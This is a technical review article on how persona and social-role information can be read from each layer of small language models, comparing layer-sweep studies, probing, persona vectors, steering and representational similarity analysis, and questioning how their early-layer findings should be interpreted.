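# Persona and social-role information across the layers of small language models

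## Personas, layers and what a layer sweep measures

In language model research, a persona is the character, set of traits or identity that a model answers as. It can come from a sentence in the prompt ("You are a nurse"), from training, or from directly editing the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. A social role is a persona defined by a position in society, such as a parent, a hospital administrator or a central bank governor. Social scientists prompt models with such roles to stand in for survey respondents or whole populations, which is one reason to study what happens inside a model when it is given a role. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, point out that if a model reasons at the same scale as a governor and as a worried parent, a simulation with many roles may contain only one perspective, worded differently.

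A language model is a stack of layers, and a layer sweep repeats one measurement at every layer to find where information about the persona appears. In several sweeps, a signal appears in the first few layers, but it may reflect only the words that name the persona.

Most of the evidence comes from small models, meaning those with up to about 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This cutoff is a convention. It includes Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and excludes the models of 14 to 70 billion parameters in some related studies. Models below 4 billion parameters form a separate group with far fewer results.

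### One prompt through the stack

A model given the prompt "You are a central bank governor. How should we deal with rising rents?" first splits it into about fifteen tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an integer ID, which the model replaces with a vector called the token's embedding, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes in its account of inference. At this stage, "governor" has the same embedding whether "central bank" or "prison" comes before it.

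Then come the layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "governor" can take something from "central" and "bank". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP (some papers call it a feed-forward network), works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that for token $t$ at layer $\ell$

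$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is attention's contribution and $m$ the MLP's. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. At the top, an output layer turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a step that *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference* (2024) calls the classification layer. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

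Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "governor" therefore holds no information about rents at any layer, because they come up later in the prompt, while the vector at the closing question mark can draw on the whole prompt from layer 1 onwards. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 2 writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. A role recovered at layer 20 may therefore have been written by layer 2.

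Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 18 is halfway up Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and slightly past halfway in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. The early or shallow layers are the first quarter, which ends at layer 9 in Qwen3-8B and layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### The measurements

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression fitted to a model's activations, the vectors it computes. A researcher runs the model on many persona prompts, stores the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of those numbers to predict a label, such as "institution" or "private person". If the probe scores well on prompts it was not fitted to, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might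 construct the answer itself. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) subtract the score that the same probe reaches on shuffled labels, and call the difference selectivity. This removes what a probe can achieve by fitting noise, but not the effect of real correlates of the label, which usually include the wording of the prompt.

A persona vector needs no fitting at all. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which follows a recipe that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives the plainest version. The model answers under a prompt that induces a trait ("Respond like a strategic planner.") and under one that suppresses it ("Do not plan or outline."), and the persona vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the mean activations:

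$$v_\ell = \bar{a}_\ell(Y^+) - \bar{a}_\ell(Y^-)$$

Here $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are the two sets of answers. Some studies clean them first. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which works on Qwen 2.5-7B, had another model rate every answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and kept a pair only if the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative one less. Qin and colleagues extended the recipe to 75 roles on five levels, from the individual up to the nation. They subtracted the mean vector for the two lowest levels from the mean for the two highest and named the result the Granularity Axis; a role's score is its position along that line. (They put the central bank governor at level 4, institutions. Five independent raters later gave it a median of 5.)

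The cosine similarity of two vectors, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the Granularity Axis has a cosine similarity of 0.972 with the direction along which the 75 role vectors vary most, so social scale is close to being the main difference between the roles in that model.

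Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, asks whether a whole set of items has the right arrangement. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied it to Mistral-7B with 169 demographic groups, each a pair of attributes such as Asian and Hindu. For every two groups he computed how far apart their real answers lie in Pew surveys, and how far apart the model's activations lie when a prompt names them. RSA is then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances:

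$$\rho_\ell = \mathrm{Spearman}\left(\{D_{ij}^{\mathrm{real}}\}, \{D_{ij}^{\ell}\}\right)$$

A high value means that groups who answer alike are represented close together inside the model. Robbani's results also show that a sweep of only the residual stream can miss a persona signal carried by a few components, because the stream adds up the outputs of many components. For groups defined by religion and party, the best single attention head (one of 32 parallel units in each layer's attention) reached 0.44 on data not used to choose it, compared with 0.17 for the best layer of the residual stream. Random projections of the stream to the size of a head reached 0.18, so the head's smaller size does not explain its higher score.

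Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another and measures how the output changes, whereas probes, persona vectors and RSA leave the activations unchanged. With the rent question, a researcher could run the worried-parent prompt, save the layer 11 activations at the role words, and paste them over the corresponding activations in the governor run to check whether the advice shifts from interest rates to household budgets. The model itself produced the pasted values, but it may never produce them in combination with the rest of the governor prompt.

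Steering adds a vector at each step of generation,

$$\tilde{a}_\ell(t) = a_\ell(t) + \alpha v_\ell$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Qin and colleagues tried it on nearly the example question, "How should we deal with rising housing costs?" Pushed hard towards the individual end, Qwen3-8B suggested roommates and a talk with the landlord; pushed the other way, it offered regulatory reform and international cooperation. They picked those answers by hand, and the scored runs, at lower strength, are tamer. On twelve prompts about local problems, steering at layer 18 moved Llama-3.1-8B from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale of social scope. On forty general policy prompts the opposite push lowered its score from 4.53 to 3.13, but seventeen of the forty answers came out repetitive or incoherent.

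### Where the activations come from

Each of these measurements needs a vector, and the model has one for each token at each layer. A layer sweep keeps the token fixed and varies the layer, so its curve describes only that token. Some studies use the role words, some use the last token of the prompt, and many average over all the tokens of the generated answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* averages over the answer, as does *Persona Matters* (2026), which then steers the model at about half its depth. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses the last token of each sentence in 200 matched pairs for each of the Big Five personality traits. These studies all call their results persona or trait vectors, but they don't all take them from the same tokens.

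Qin and colleagues checked how much this matters by reading layer 18 at four positions. For the last position, they gave the model the same prewritten answer text under every role, so the output could not differ between roles. The rank correlations below compare the 75 roles' positions on an axis with their levels. The variance shares come from a separate set of matched prompts. They give the share of variation explained by social scale, out of what remains after accounting for emotional tone, formality and subject.

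| Read-out position (layer 18) | Qwen3-8B: rank correlation | Qwen3-8B: variance share | Llama-3.1-8B: rank correlation | Llama-3.1-8B: variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of role prompt | 0.965 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.743 |
| End of question | 0.943 | 0.553 | 0.954 | 0.381 |
| Just before the answer | 0.958 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.714 |
| Mean over identical answer text | 0.934 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 0.153 |

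In Qwen3-8B, social scale accounts for most of the variance at the end of the role prompt but very little by the time the model is processing answer text. The correlations alone don't reveal this difference. "The last prompt token" can mean either the end of the question or the final position before the answer, which are only a few formatting tokens apart but give 0.553 and 0.864 respectively. The directions also differ. In Qwen3-8B, the axis from the role prompt has a cosine of only 0.160 with the axis from averaged free answers, a squared overlap of less than 3 percent.

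This comparison covers one layer, so it does not show how the four curves would run across depth. Tikhomirova and Wulff measured curves across layers for single words, not personas, in generative models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and some small text encoders. They probed for 58 word properties, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, using representations of each word alone, inside a fixed question, or averaged over fifty natural sentences. Words read alone gave uneven profiles with later peaks, while words in context gave flat profiles that kept 80 to 90 percent of the best score through much of the network. The choice of method affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Averaging over freely generated answers has a further problem, because a governor persona's answers contain a governor's vocabulary, which can already be detected at the first layer.

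### Why an early signal looked surprising

The expectation that early layers handle wording comes largely from work on BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions to fill in missing words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave probes access to one more layer at a time and measured how much each added layer helped on eight labelling tasks. Parts of speech came first, then phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *A Matter of Framing* (2020) states the general view of the time, that lower layers hold surface information and higher layers hold hierarchical and semantic information.

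On that view a persona ought to arrive late. What a central bank governor would care about is further from the letters on the page than anything in Tenney's list. Yet Qin and colleagues found the average scores of their five levels in the right order at layer 3 in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, less than a tenth of the way up. The order then broke for two or three layers and held from layer 8 in Qwen3-8B and layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B almost to the top. (Their sweep averaged over freely generated answers, which leaves the vocabulary problem open at exactly the depth where it bites hardest.)

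The surprise was perhaps larger than the 2019 results warranted. Tenney and colleagues saw that most examples became solvable within layers 1 to 7 of the 24-layer BERT, which they attributed to shallow statistics that allow a good guess. In one sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city, and labelled it a sports team only in later layers, once its role in the sentence was clear. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that information for a single task was spread over different parts of a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, and they doubted that the pipeline was so orderly.

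*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) offers a newer account, based on generative models. It deleted and swapped whole layers and proposed four stages. In the first, the model uses nearby words to join raw tokens into coherent entities. This stage would combine "central", "bank" and "governor" into one entity, so a role's *name* should be readable early. If an early layer already placed the governor near the education minister and far from the shopkeeper, that would be harder to explain this way, unless the words alone were enough to place them.

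"Emergence" can mean two things here. A persona signal can emerge across the layers of a finished model during a single run, or it can emerge during training, between one saved version of the model (a checkpoint) and the next. A layer sweep on one checkpoint measures only emergence across layers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about training in *The Assistant Axis*. They found nearly identical main directions of persona variation in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests that these directions exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant, though a model with 27 billion parameters is well outside the small range.

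### Readable, correlated, used

A sweep that finds the governor role at layer 3 could support any of three claims. The weakest is that the role is readable there, meaning that a probe or some other read-out can recover it. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it, and that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove it is absent.

A stronger claim is that the signal is behaviour-correlated, meaning that it varies with what the model does. Lu and colleagues found that, in their larger models, a position further from the default assistant predicts harmful or bizarre replies. Persona prompts, though, easily produce such correlations. The word "governor" in the prompt influences both the activations and the answer, so any layer that holds a copy of the word will tend to correlate with the answer, even if nothing later in the network uses that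 copy.

The strongest claim is that the model causally uses the signal, so that changing the signal changes the behaviour. Only interventions such as patching and steering can provide evidence for this. Steering shows that pushing activations in some direction has an effect, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. A patch may have no effect even if the model uses the signal, because other layers or tokens may hold a second copy. The term "behaviour-relevant" fits all three claims, so readers have to check which measurement supports it.

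Robbani separates claims similarly, except that his middle grade is agreement with human survey data rather than with the model's own behaviour. In Mistral-7B, he found one head in layer 11 that arranges the groups to match real opinion for all six pairs of attributes he tested, yet patching that head alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by about 0.004, compared with a prediction error of about 0.37. When he patched all 32 heads of layer 11 together, the only effect that survived correction for multiple tests was for groups defined by race and political ideology, a pair for which the model's internal arrangement matches real opinion relatively poorly. He has so far patched only this model, and only one layer at a time, so redundant copies of the information in other layers could explain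 some of the missing effects.

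## Studies that read persona and role information layer by layer

Layer sweeps mostly test the weakest of these three claims, that the persona is readable at some depth, and they disagree about where. Five studies from 2025 and 2026, which are only part of the literature, show how widely the results vary. In one, social roles become ordered at layer 3. In another, personality concepts become readable about a fifth of the way up. A third finds the large differences between personas in the final third of the network, and a fourth finds beliefs and desires in layers 0 to 3. The fifth covers only three depths but sorts the information at each depth by kind. The choice of model can't explain much of this variation, because three of the five studies used the same one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The studies differ in the task, the token and how they define a signal's location.

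### Social roles in generated answers

Of the five studies, only Qin and colleagues gave their models a broad set of social roles. Their 75 roles are divided equally among five levels: individuals (a worried parent), groups and communities (a community organizer), organizations (a hospital administrator), institutions (a central bank governor), and nations and other very large actors (the World Bank president). They defined the levels by whom the role represents and how far its routine decisions reach, and left out emotion, prestige and style. In each role, the models answered 240 questions taken from Lu and colleagues under five wordings of the role prompt, which gave 90,000 answers per model, plus 1,200 with no role. One wording emphasizes the role's scale and time horizon, which comes close to naming the property under study, but at layer 18 the levels keep their order when any one wording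 is used alone.

Each role has one vector per layer, computed by averaging the activations over all tokens in each answer and then averaging over the role's 1,200 answers. The Granularity Axis contrasts the thirty roles at levels 4 and 5 with the thirty at levels 1 and 2, so only the organizations, at level 3, have positions that are not influenced by how the axis was built.

At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the average scores of the five levels are 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3. Organizations are in the middle, as expected, and institutions and nations are almost tied. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B follow the same pattern over a smaller range (−0.9, 1.2, 2.1, 3.2 and 3.3). With no role in the prompt, both models score between organizations and institutions, far from the score for the worried parent.

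Qin and colleagues repeated the construction at every layer and checked whether the five averages came in the right order. In both models, the order is correct at layer 3. It is wrong at layers 5 to 7 in Qwen3-8B and at layers 4 and 5 in Llama-3.1-8B, then correct at every later layer up to layer 35 in Qwen3-8B and layer 31 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A layer can fail this test even if only two neighboring levels swap places. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, institutions and nations are 0.65 apart, compared with 10.6 for individuals and groups, so a small change in scores could swap the top two levels and leave the rest of the scale intact. Qin and colleagues don't report which levels changed places, but they report that the rank correlation between scores and levels stays between about 0.93 and 0.96 across the layers of Qwen3-8B, and between 0.91 and 0.95 in Llama-3.1-8B. If those ranges include the lowest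 layers, which the wording doesn't make clear, the roles were sorted nearly as well at the layers that failed as at layer 18.

A layer can also pass too easily. The construction itself tends to put levels 4 and 5 above levels 1 and 2. Suppose it does so cleanly and everything else is luck: twenty orders of the five levels remain possible, and one of them is right. A pass at layer 3 is therefore modest evidence. The unbroken run is better evidence, though it is worth much less than 28 independent passes, since each layer inherits most of its residual stream from the one before. (When the researchers rebuilt the axis for each permutation in a stricter test, the rank correlation was not significant.)

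The unbroken run of layers with a social-scale signal begins at a relative depth of 0.22 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B, inside the first quarter of both models. This count leaves out a brief signal at layer 3, which the paper does not treat as the start. The paper calls social scale a "middle/later-layer" phenomenon, which makes sense as a response to the concern that layer 18 was a lucky choice, since the run covers every middle and late layer. The label also matches where most of the run lies and where the main experiments were done, but it describes the start of the signal poorly.

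The roles' vocabulary alone could also produce the order at layer 3, because averaging over 1,200 answers cancels out the content of the questions but not the words each role habitually uses.

### Traits as concepts and traits as statements

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses the 60 short statements of the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire with twelve statements for each of five traits. The prompt tells the model that it is a classifier, lists the five trait names, gives one statement and then lists the names again. The model only has to recognize which trait the statement belongs to. The study involves no persona and uses no generated answers.

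At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the final token's activations for 59 statements and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 60. Guessing would score 20 percent. They tested seven models, four with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three with 2 to 3 billion. In all seven, accuracy rises steeply, is high by a relative depth of about 0.2 (layer 6 or 7 in a 32-layer model), and stays high through the last layer. In Llama-3-8B it is highest at layer 16, halfway through the model. Each statement accounts for 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, though, so a peak among such similar scores doesn't mean much.

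The early rise is in one respect easier to interpret than the result for social roles. The final token is the same in all 60 prompts, and so is its vector before the first layer. Any information the probe detects there a few layers later must have come from the statement through attention. That information could still be mostly vocabulary. The questionnaire divides its traits into fifteen narrower facets with four statements each, so the training set always contains three similar statements from the same facet as the one left out. Harada and Hamada suggest that the trait concepts arise from "common vocabulary, evaluative language, and contextual patterns".

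They also looked for single neurons, meaning units inside the MLPs. For each unit they ranked the 60 statements by how strongly it responded at the final token, and scored how consistently the statements for one trait came first. They then took the 1,000 best units for each trait in Llama-3-8B. These cluster in two bands, at layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The traits differ, however. Units for agreeableness are already plentiful in the earliest layers, while units for negative emotionality and open-mindedness are scarce until the middle of the network. The accuracy curve, which is flat from early on, hides most of this. (Setting these neurons to extreme values moved the probe's verdict far more reliably than the label the model generated.)

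*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result, with large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. The researchers used fourteen sets of statements, each about one personality trait, ethical theory or political view. For the extravert persona, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" is a matching statement and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" is a non-matching one. A language model had written and labelled the statements, and the researchers kept only sets with at least 300 confidently labelled matching statements and 300 non-matching ones. They fed the statements to Llama-3-8B, Granite-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned models with 32 layers, and stored the activations at each statement's last token. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to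 the few directions with the most variation, and measured how far apart the matching and non-matching statements lay.

The distance between the centres of the two groups is largest at layers 20 to 31 in all three models. For agreeableness in Llama-3-8B, it grows nearly seventyfold, from 0.40 at layer 1 to 27.57 at layer 31. But vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as layers add to them, and doubling every vector's length would double this distance without making the groups easier to tell apart. The silhouette score is unaffected by such scaling. It compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group; 0 means that the groups overlap, and 1 that they are compact and far apart. For the five personality traits, it ranges from 0.50 to 0.64 at layer 1 and from 0.79 to 0.81 at layer 31. The Calinski-Harabasz index, which also ignores vector length, rises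 five- to tenfold. The groups therefore do separate further in the late layers, but by the silhouette score roughly two thirds to three quarters of the final separation is already present at layer 1.

The distinctions in the late layers are also less specific than the word "persona" suggests. Cintas and colleagues used a method called Deep Scan to find the coordinates in the last layer of Llama-3-8B that best mark each persona. For each coordinate of a statement's vector, Deep Scan calculates the share of comparison statements with a higher value. It then looks for the set of statements and coordinates where these shares are jointly most unusual. The selected coordinates distinguished agreeable statements from non-agreeable ones with a precision of 0.997, but precision fell to 0.42 when the comparison statements matched the other personality traits. For openness, it fell from almost 1 to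 0.52. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of statements in the two tests, but much of the separation for these traits seems to be between flattering and unflattering self-descriptions, and agreeable and open people both describe themselves in flattering terms. For moral nihilism, which is less flattering, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.96.

Harada and Hamada attribute the disagreement to the task. They argue that their probes test whether a model recognizes a trait, while persona studies test how a trait shows up in what the model writes, which may depend on later layers. This explanation fits a study by Ju and colleagues, which they also cite, that looked at the personality of responses. It fits the study by Cintas and colleagues poorly, because there too the model only read statements. A simpler explanation is that Harada and Hamada looked for the layer where accuracy becomes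 high, while Cintas and colleagues looked for the layer where the distance between groups is greatest. A linear boundary can separate two groups well at layer 7 even if the distance between them keeps growing until layer 31.

Even the same measure can show opposite trends across layers, as silhouette scores do here. Harada and Hamada calculated theirs after projecting activations onto a plane with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together but distorts larger distances. Their scores are higher in the shallow and middle layers and tend to fall after that, while the probe's accuracy stays high. They compared five traits with one another, whereas Cintas and colleagues compared the two sides of one trait, so the two curves need not agree. Taking either curve as the depth profile of "personality" would be misleading.

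### Who is speaking

All of these measurements start from labels that the researchers chose. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, started from the model's own activations and used sparse autoencoders to take them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a layer's activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

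$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of its activation, which is zero for most directions. A direction together with its activation is called a feature. Features are often easier to interpret than single neurons because many respond to one recognizable thing. The main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, with published autoencoders of about 65,000 features each at layers 9, 17 and 22.

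The model wrote 42,500 short passages in three settings. In the first it answered emotional messages as its usual assistant self, and in the second as a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third it wrote stories with characters of its own. The researchers read features at the five formatting tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" (in the user's message) and "I" (in the answer). They dropped features that were rarely active or about equally active everywhere. At the formatting tokens, they also dropped any that became inactive when "You are" was changed to "You're" or "Respond as". Finally, they tested each remaining feature by adding it to the model's activations and subtracting it, and kept those with a consistent effect on the text. This filtering reduced the number of features from thousands to a few hundred.

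| Features in Gemma-3-4B | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active before filtering | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Narrative (more vivid, literary text) | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone (childlike, gritty, formal) | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept (animals, teaching, machinery) | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Bringing out the assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Present in the assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |

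The early layer, layer 9, has a good deal of information about the kind of speaking but very little about who is speaking. One feature there is active in 7.7 percent of the assistant's passages and in 91 to 100 percent of a persona's, depending on the persona. A second is active in 4.3 percent of the assistant's passages, nearly all of the janitor's, the robot's and the dog's, and 45 percent of the English teacher's. The teacher is the persona most like the assistant by other measures too. Danilov and colleagues interpret the two features as part of a mode in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one. The tone and concept features at layer 9 are little more than "technology" for the robot and "dog" for the dog. By layer 17, the janitor has features for hard work and grittiness, and the teacher has one for friendliness.

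This raises the possibility that an early persona signal encodes only that the model is playing some persona, not which one. A probe trained to tell assistant from persona would not show whether this is the case.

The evidence has some gaps. The positions analyzed exclude the role prompt, so a feature active on the word "dog" in "You are a dog named Poppy" would not count, even if it appeared in an early layer. The last filter keeps only features with a visible effect on the output, and sampling three depths cannot show where a feature first appears. Layer 9 of 34 is also just past the first quarter. In a replication on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers read layer 7 of 32, which is within the first quarter, along with layers 15 and 23. The number of features common to the assistant and all four personas again fell with depth, from 45 to 17 to 10. But the cleanest feature for being in character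 appeared at layer 15, where it was active in almost all of the personas' passages and none of the assistant's. Danilov and colleagues suspect that it emerges earlier, but so far the claim that this mode is in place by a quarter of the way through the layers rests on one model with 4 billion parameters.

### Other people's beliefs and desires

Of these studies, *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) reports the earliest layers, 0 to 3. It examines theory of mind, meaning where a model represents what the people in a dialogue believe, want and intend, rather than a persona for the model to adopt. The result is relevant here because inferring these states of mind would seem to need more than wording, yet they appear in the earliest layers.

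The experiment used two copies of the same model. The first copy read a dialogue in which two people divided up food, water and firewood for a trip, or one tried to persuade the other of something. The second copy received the first copy's activations from one layer and had to answer a question about the dialogue, such as how much each person wanted each item. Its accuracy served as a measure of how much of that information the layer contained. The experiment tested about ten layers each in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some results for Llama-3-8B follow, in percent.

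| Source of the activations | Agent 1's desire (negotiation) | Agent 2's belief (negotiation) | Persuadee's intention (persuasion) | Persuader's belief (persuasion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Base" | 39.80 | 27.43 | 87.78 | 65.85 |
| Layer 0 | 37.41 | 20.53 | 88.48 | 60.16 |
| Layer 2 | 40.79 | 27.85 | 87.13 | 60.98 |
| Layer 6 | 38.96 | 25.74 | 88.12 | 55.83 |
| Layer 10 | 22.36 | 11.95 | 72.61 | 42.55 |
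| Layer 24 | 2.39 | 5.91 | 8.58 | 6.78 |

Li and colleagues don't report chance accuracy. If a correct desire means ranking all three items, a blind guess would be right one time in six, but they don't explain the scoring. They give a row called "Base" instead, without defining it. Across both models, both kinds of dialogue, both speakers and all three mental states, the best layer scores below Base in nine of 24 comparisons. Where a layer does beat Base, the margin can be tiny, as with the persuadee's intention. So "decodable in layers 0 to 3" holds in the sense that accuracy is usually highest there, but it is unknown how much that accuracy exceeds what the second copy could get without the dialogue.

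The second copy is a much more serious problem because, unlike a linear probe, this decoder is a complete language model. Layer 0 activations are still very close to the text of the dialogue, and an 8-billion-parameter model given something close to the text can make the inference itself. High accuracy at layer 0 may therefore show only that the dialogue can still be recovered from those activations.

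The collapse in later layers is doubtful for a similar reason. At layer 24, the score for the persuadee's intention drops to 8.58 percent, a tenth of the score at layer 0. A decoder that lacked the information could still guess, and the Base score suggests that guessing may do very well on this question. The steep fall therefore suggests that activations from deep layers interfere with the second copy, whatever they contain. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the negotiation data. They measured how much the activations reduce a probe's uncertainty about the label, and they report the highest values in the early layers. This supports their claim better than the decoding does, although a linear probe at that depth can also draw on words like "firewood".

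The range of layers 0 to 3 fits the negotiation data well, with 11 of the 12 best scores inside it. For persuasion, 8 of the 12 best scores are in that range, and the others fall at layers 4, 6 and 10. Li and colleagues see a sequence in Llama-3-8B, with scores for the persuader's belief peaking at layer 2, desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6, and compare it to human cognitive development. But the intention score is 43.44 at layer 6 and 42.43 at layer 2, and the desire score changes by less than two percentage points between layers 2 and 6. Such small differences are weak evidence for a developmental sequence.

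### First layer, stable layer, peak

These studies can name different layers without contradicting each other, because they test different tasks. Sorting a questionnaire item into one of five traits requires only that enough of its content reach the end of the prompt, which a few layers of attention can achieve. Statements for and against a view can be separated at layer 1, and separating them gets easier through to the last layer. Following a role through an answer is harder. Two hundred tokens into the answer, a role word such as "governor" is far back in the text, so a layer can contain the role only if attention has retrieved it again or the answer's own words reveal it.

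The studies also differ in what they call the layer where a signal appears. The first layer above chance is the lowest one at which a measurement beats guessing. It is defined only for measures that have a chance level, and it depends on the amount of data, since a larger study of the same model can detect a smaller effect and so find an earlier "first" layer. The stable layer is the one from which the signal persists. In Qwen3-8B, the first layer above chance is layer 3 and the stable layer is layer 8. The peak is the layer where the measure is highest, and it is informative only if the curve has a clear maximum. Rank correlation for social roles barely changes with depth, and probe accuracy for questionnaire items plateaus, so a peak layer for either is close to arbitrary. The distances that Cintas and colleagues measured do have a clear peak, but they depend on the length of the vectors.

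To assess whether early layers carry a signal, it is better to compare the layers where the signal first appears and where it becomes stable, because a late peak does not show that the signal is missing earlier.

| Study | Models | Read-out position | Measure | First layer | Stable from | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Mean over the generated answer | Order of five social levels | 3 in both | 8 of 36; 6 of 32 | Almost flat |
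| Harada and Hamada | Four of 7–8B, three of 2–3B | Final prompt token | Accuracy of a linear probe, five traits | Within the first fifth | Relative depth of about 0.2 | 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B |
| Cintas and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Granite-7B, Mistral-7B | Last token of a statement | Separation of matching and non-matching statements | 1, for personality traits in Llama-3-8B | No figure | 20–31 of 32 |
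| Danilov and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens between turns, "you" and "I" | Features of sparse autoencoders | Unknown; lowest layers read are 9 of 34 and 7 of 32 | Unknown | In Gemma-3-4B, tone at 17 and concepts at 22 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue activations inserted into a second copy | Accuracy of the second copy's answers | Unclear without a chance level | Declines with depth | 0–3 in 19 of 24 comparisons |

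## Studies that compare each layer with behaviour

These curves show where persona information is readable, but not whether two personas that lie close together at some layer also act alike. To test that, researchers need a second set of distances, taken from answers instead of activations, and they need to know whose answers they are using. The most detailed study of this kind uses answers from people, not from the model.

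### Four roles, six distances

A researcher could ask a model the same policy questions in four roles: a worried parent, a shopkeeper, an education minister and a central bank governor. Counting how often the answers differ between each pair of roles gives six behavioural distances. Comparing one vector per role from a single layer, such as layer 6, gives six activation distances. RSA uses only the ranks of each set of distances, from the closest pair (1) to the furthest apart (6). With invented numbers, the result might look like this.

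| Pair | Behaviour rank | Activation rank | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and shopkeeper | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Minister and governor | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Shopkeeper and governor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Parent and minister | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Shopkeeper and minister | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Parent and governor | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With no ties, the Spearman correlation over $n$ pairs is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$$

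In a layer sweep, the behaviour ranks stay fixed and the activation ranks change from layer to layer.

A fair permutation test of the 0.89 correlation shuffles the roles rather than the pairs, because each role takes part in three of the six pairs, and one odd vector for the governor would disturb three distances at once. The test keeps the activation distances fixed, reassigns the role labels on the behavioural side in every possible way, and counts how often the correlation is at least 0.89. Four roles allow only 24 relabellings, including the true one, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.042. In this example no other relabelling reaches 0.89, so the p-value is exactly 1/24. Treating the six pairs as independent would wrongly give a p-value of about 0.017, because 12 of the 720 possible orderings produce a correlation at least that high. Neither figure is corrected for testing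 32 layers.

Asking more questions makes the distances more precise, but only adding roles increases the number of possible relabellings (five roles give 120 and six give 720).

### Demographic groups and Pew surveys

Robbani's 169 demographic groups fall into six types, such as age combined with party, with 18 to 33 groups in each. Even 18 groups allow too many relabellings to try them all, so he sampled 2,000. He calculated correlations within each type because distances between groups of different types were not comparable. Pooling all the groups gave a correlation of about 0.17 for the residual stream, although two of the types reached about 0.50 separately.

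The human distances come from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey panel in the United States. Each group's answers to a question form a distribution over an ordered scale. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far they would move. If a tenth of one group had to shift by one step, from "agree" to "neutral", the distance would be 0.1. Robbani averaged this distance over up to 300 questions that both groups had answered.

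To measure distances inside Mistral-7B, he used prompts that state a respondent's identity, such as a Democrat aged 30 to 49, without asking for an opinion. He worded each prompt in four ways, averaged the final-token activations over the four wordings, and computed cosine distances. He did this at 1,089 locations: 33 points along the residual stream (the input to the first layer and the output of all 32 layers), 1,024 attention heads, and 32 MLP outputs.

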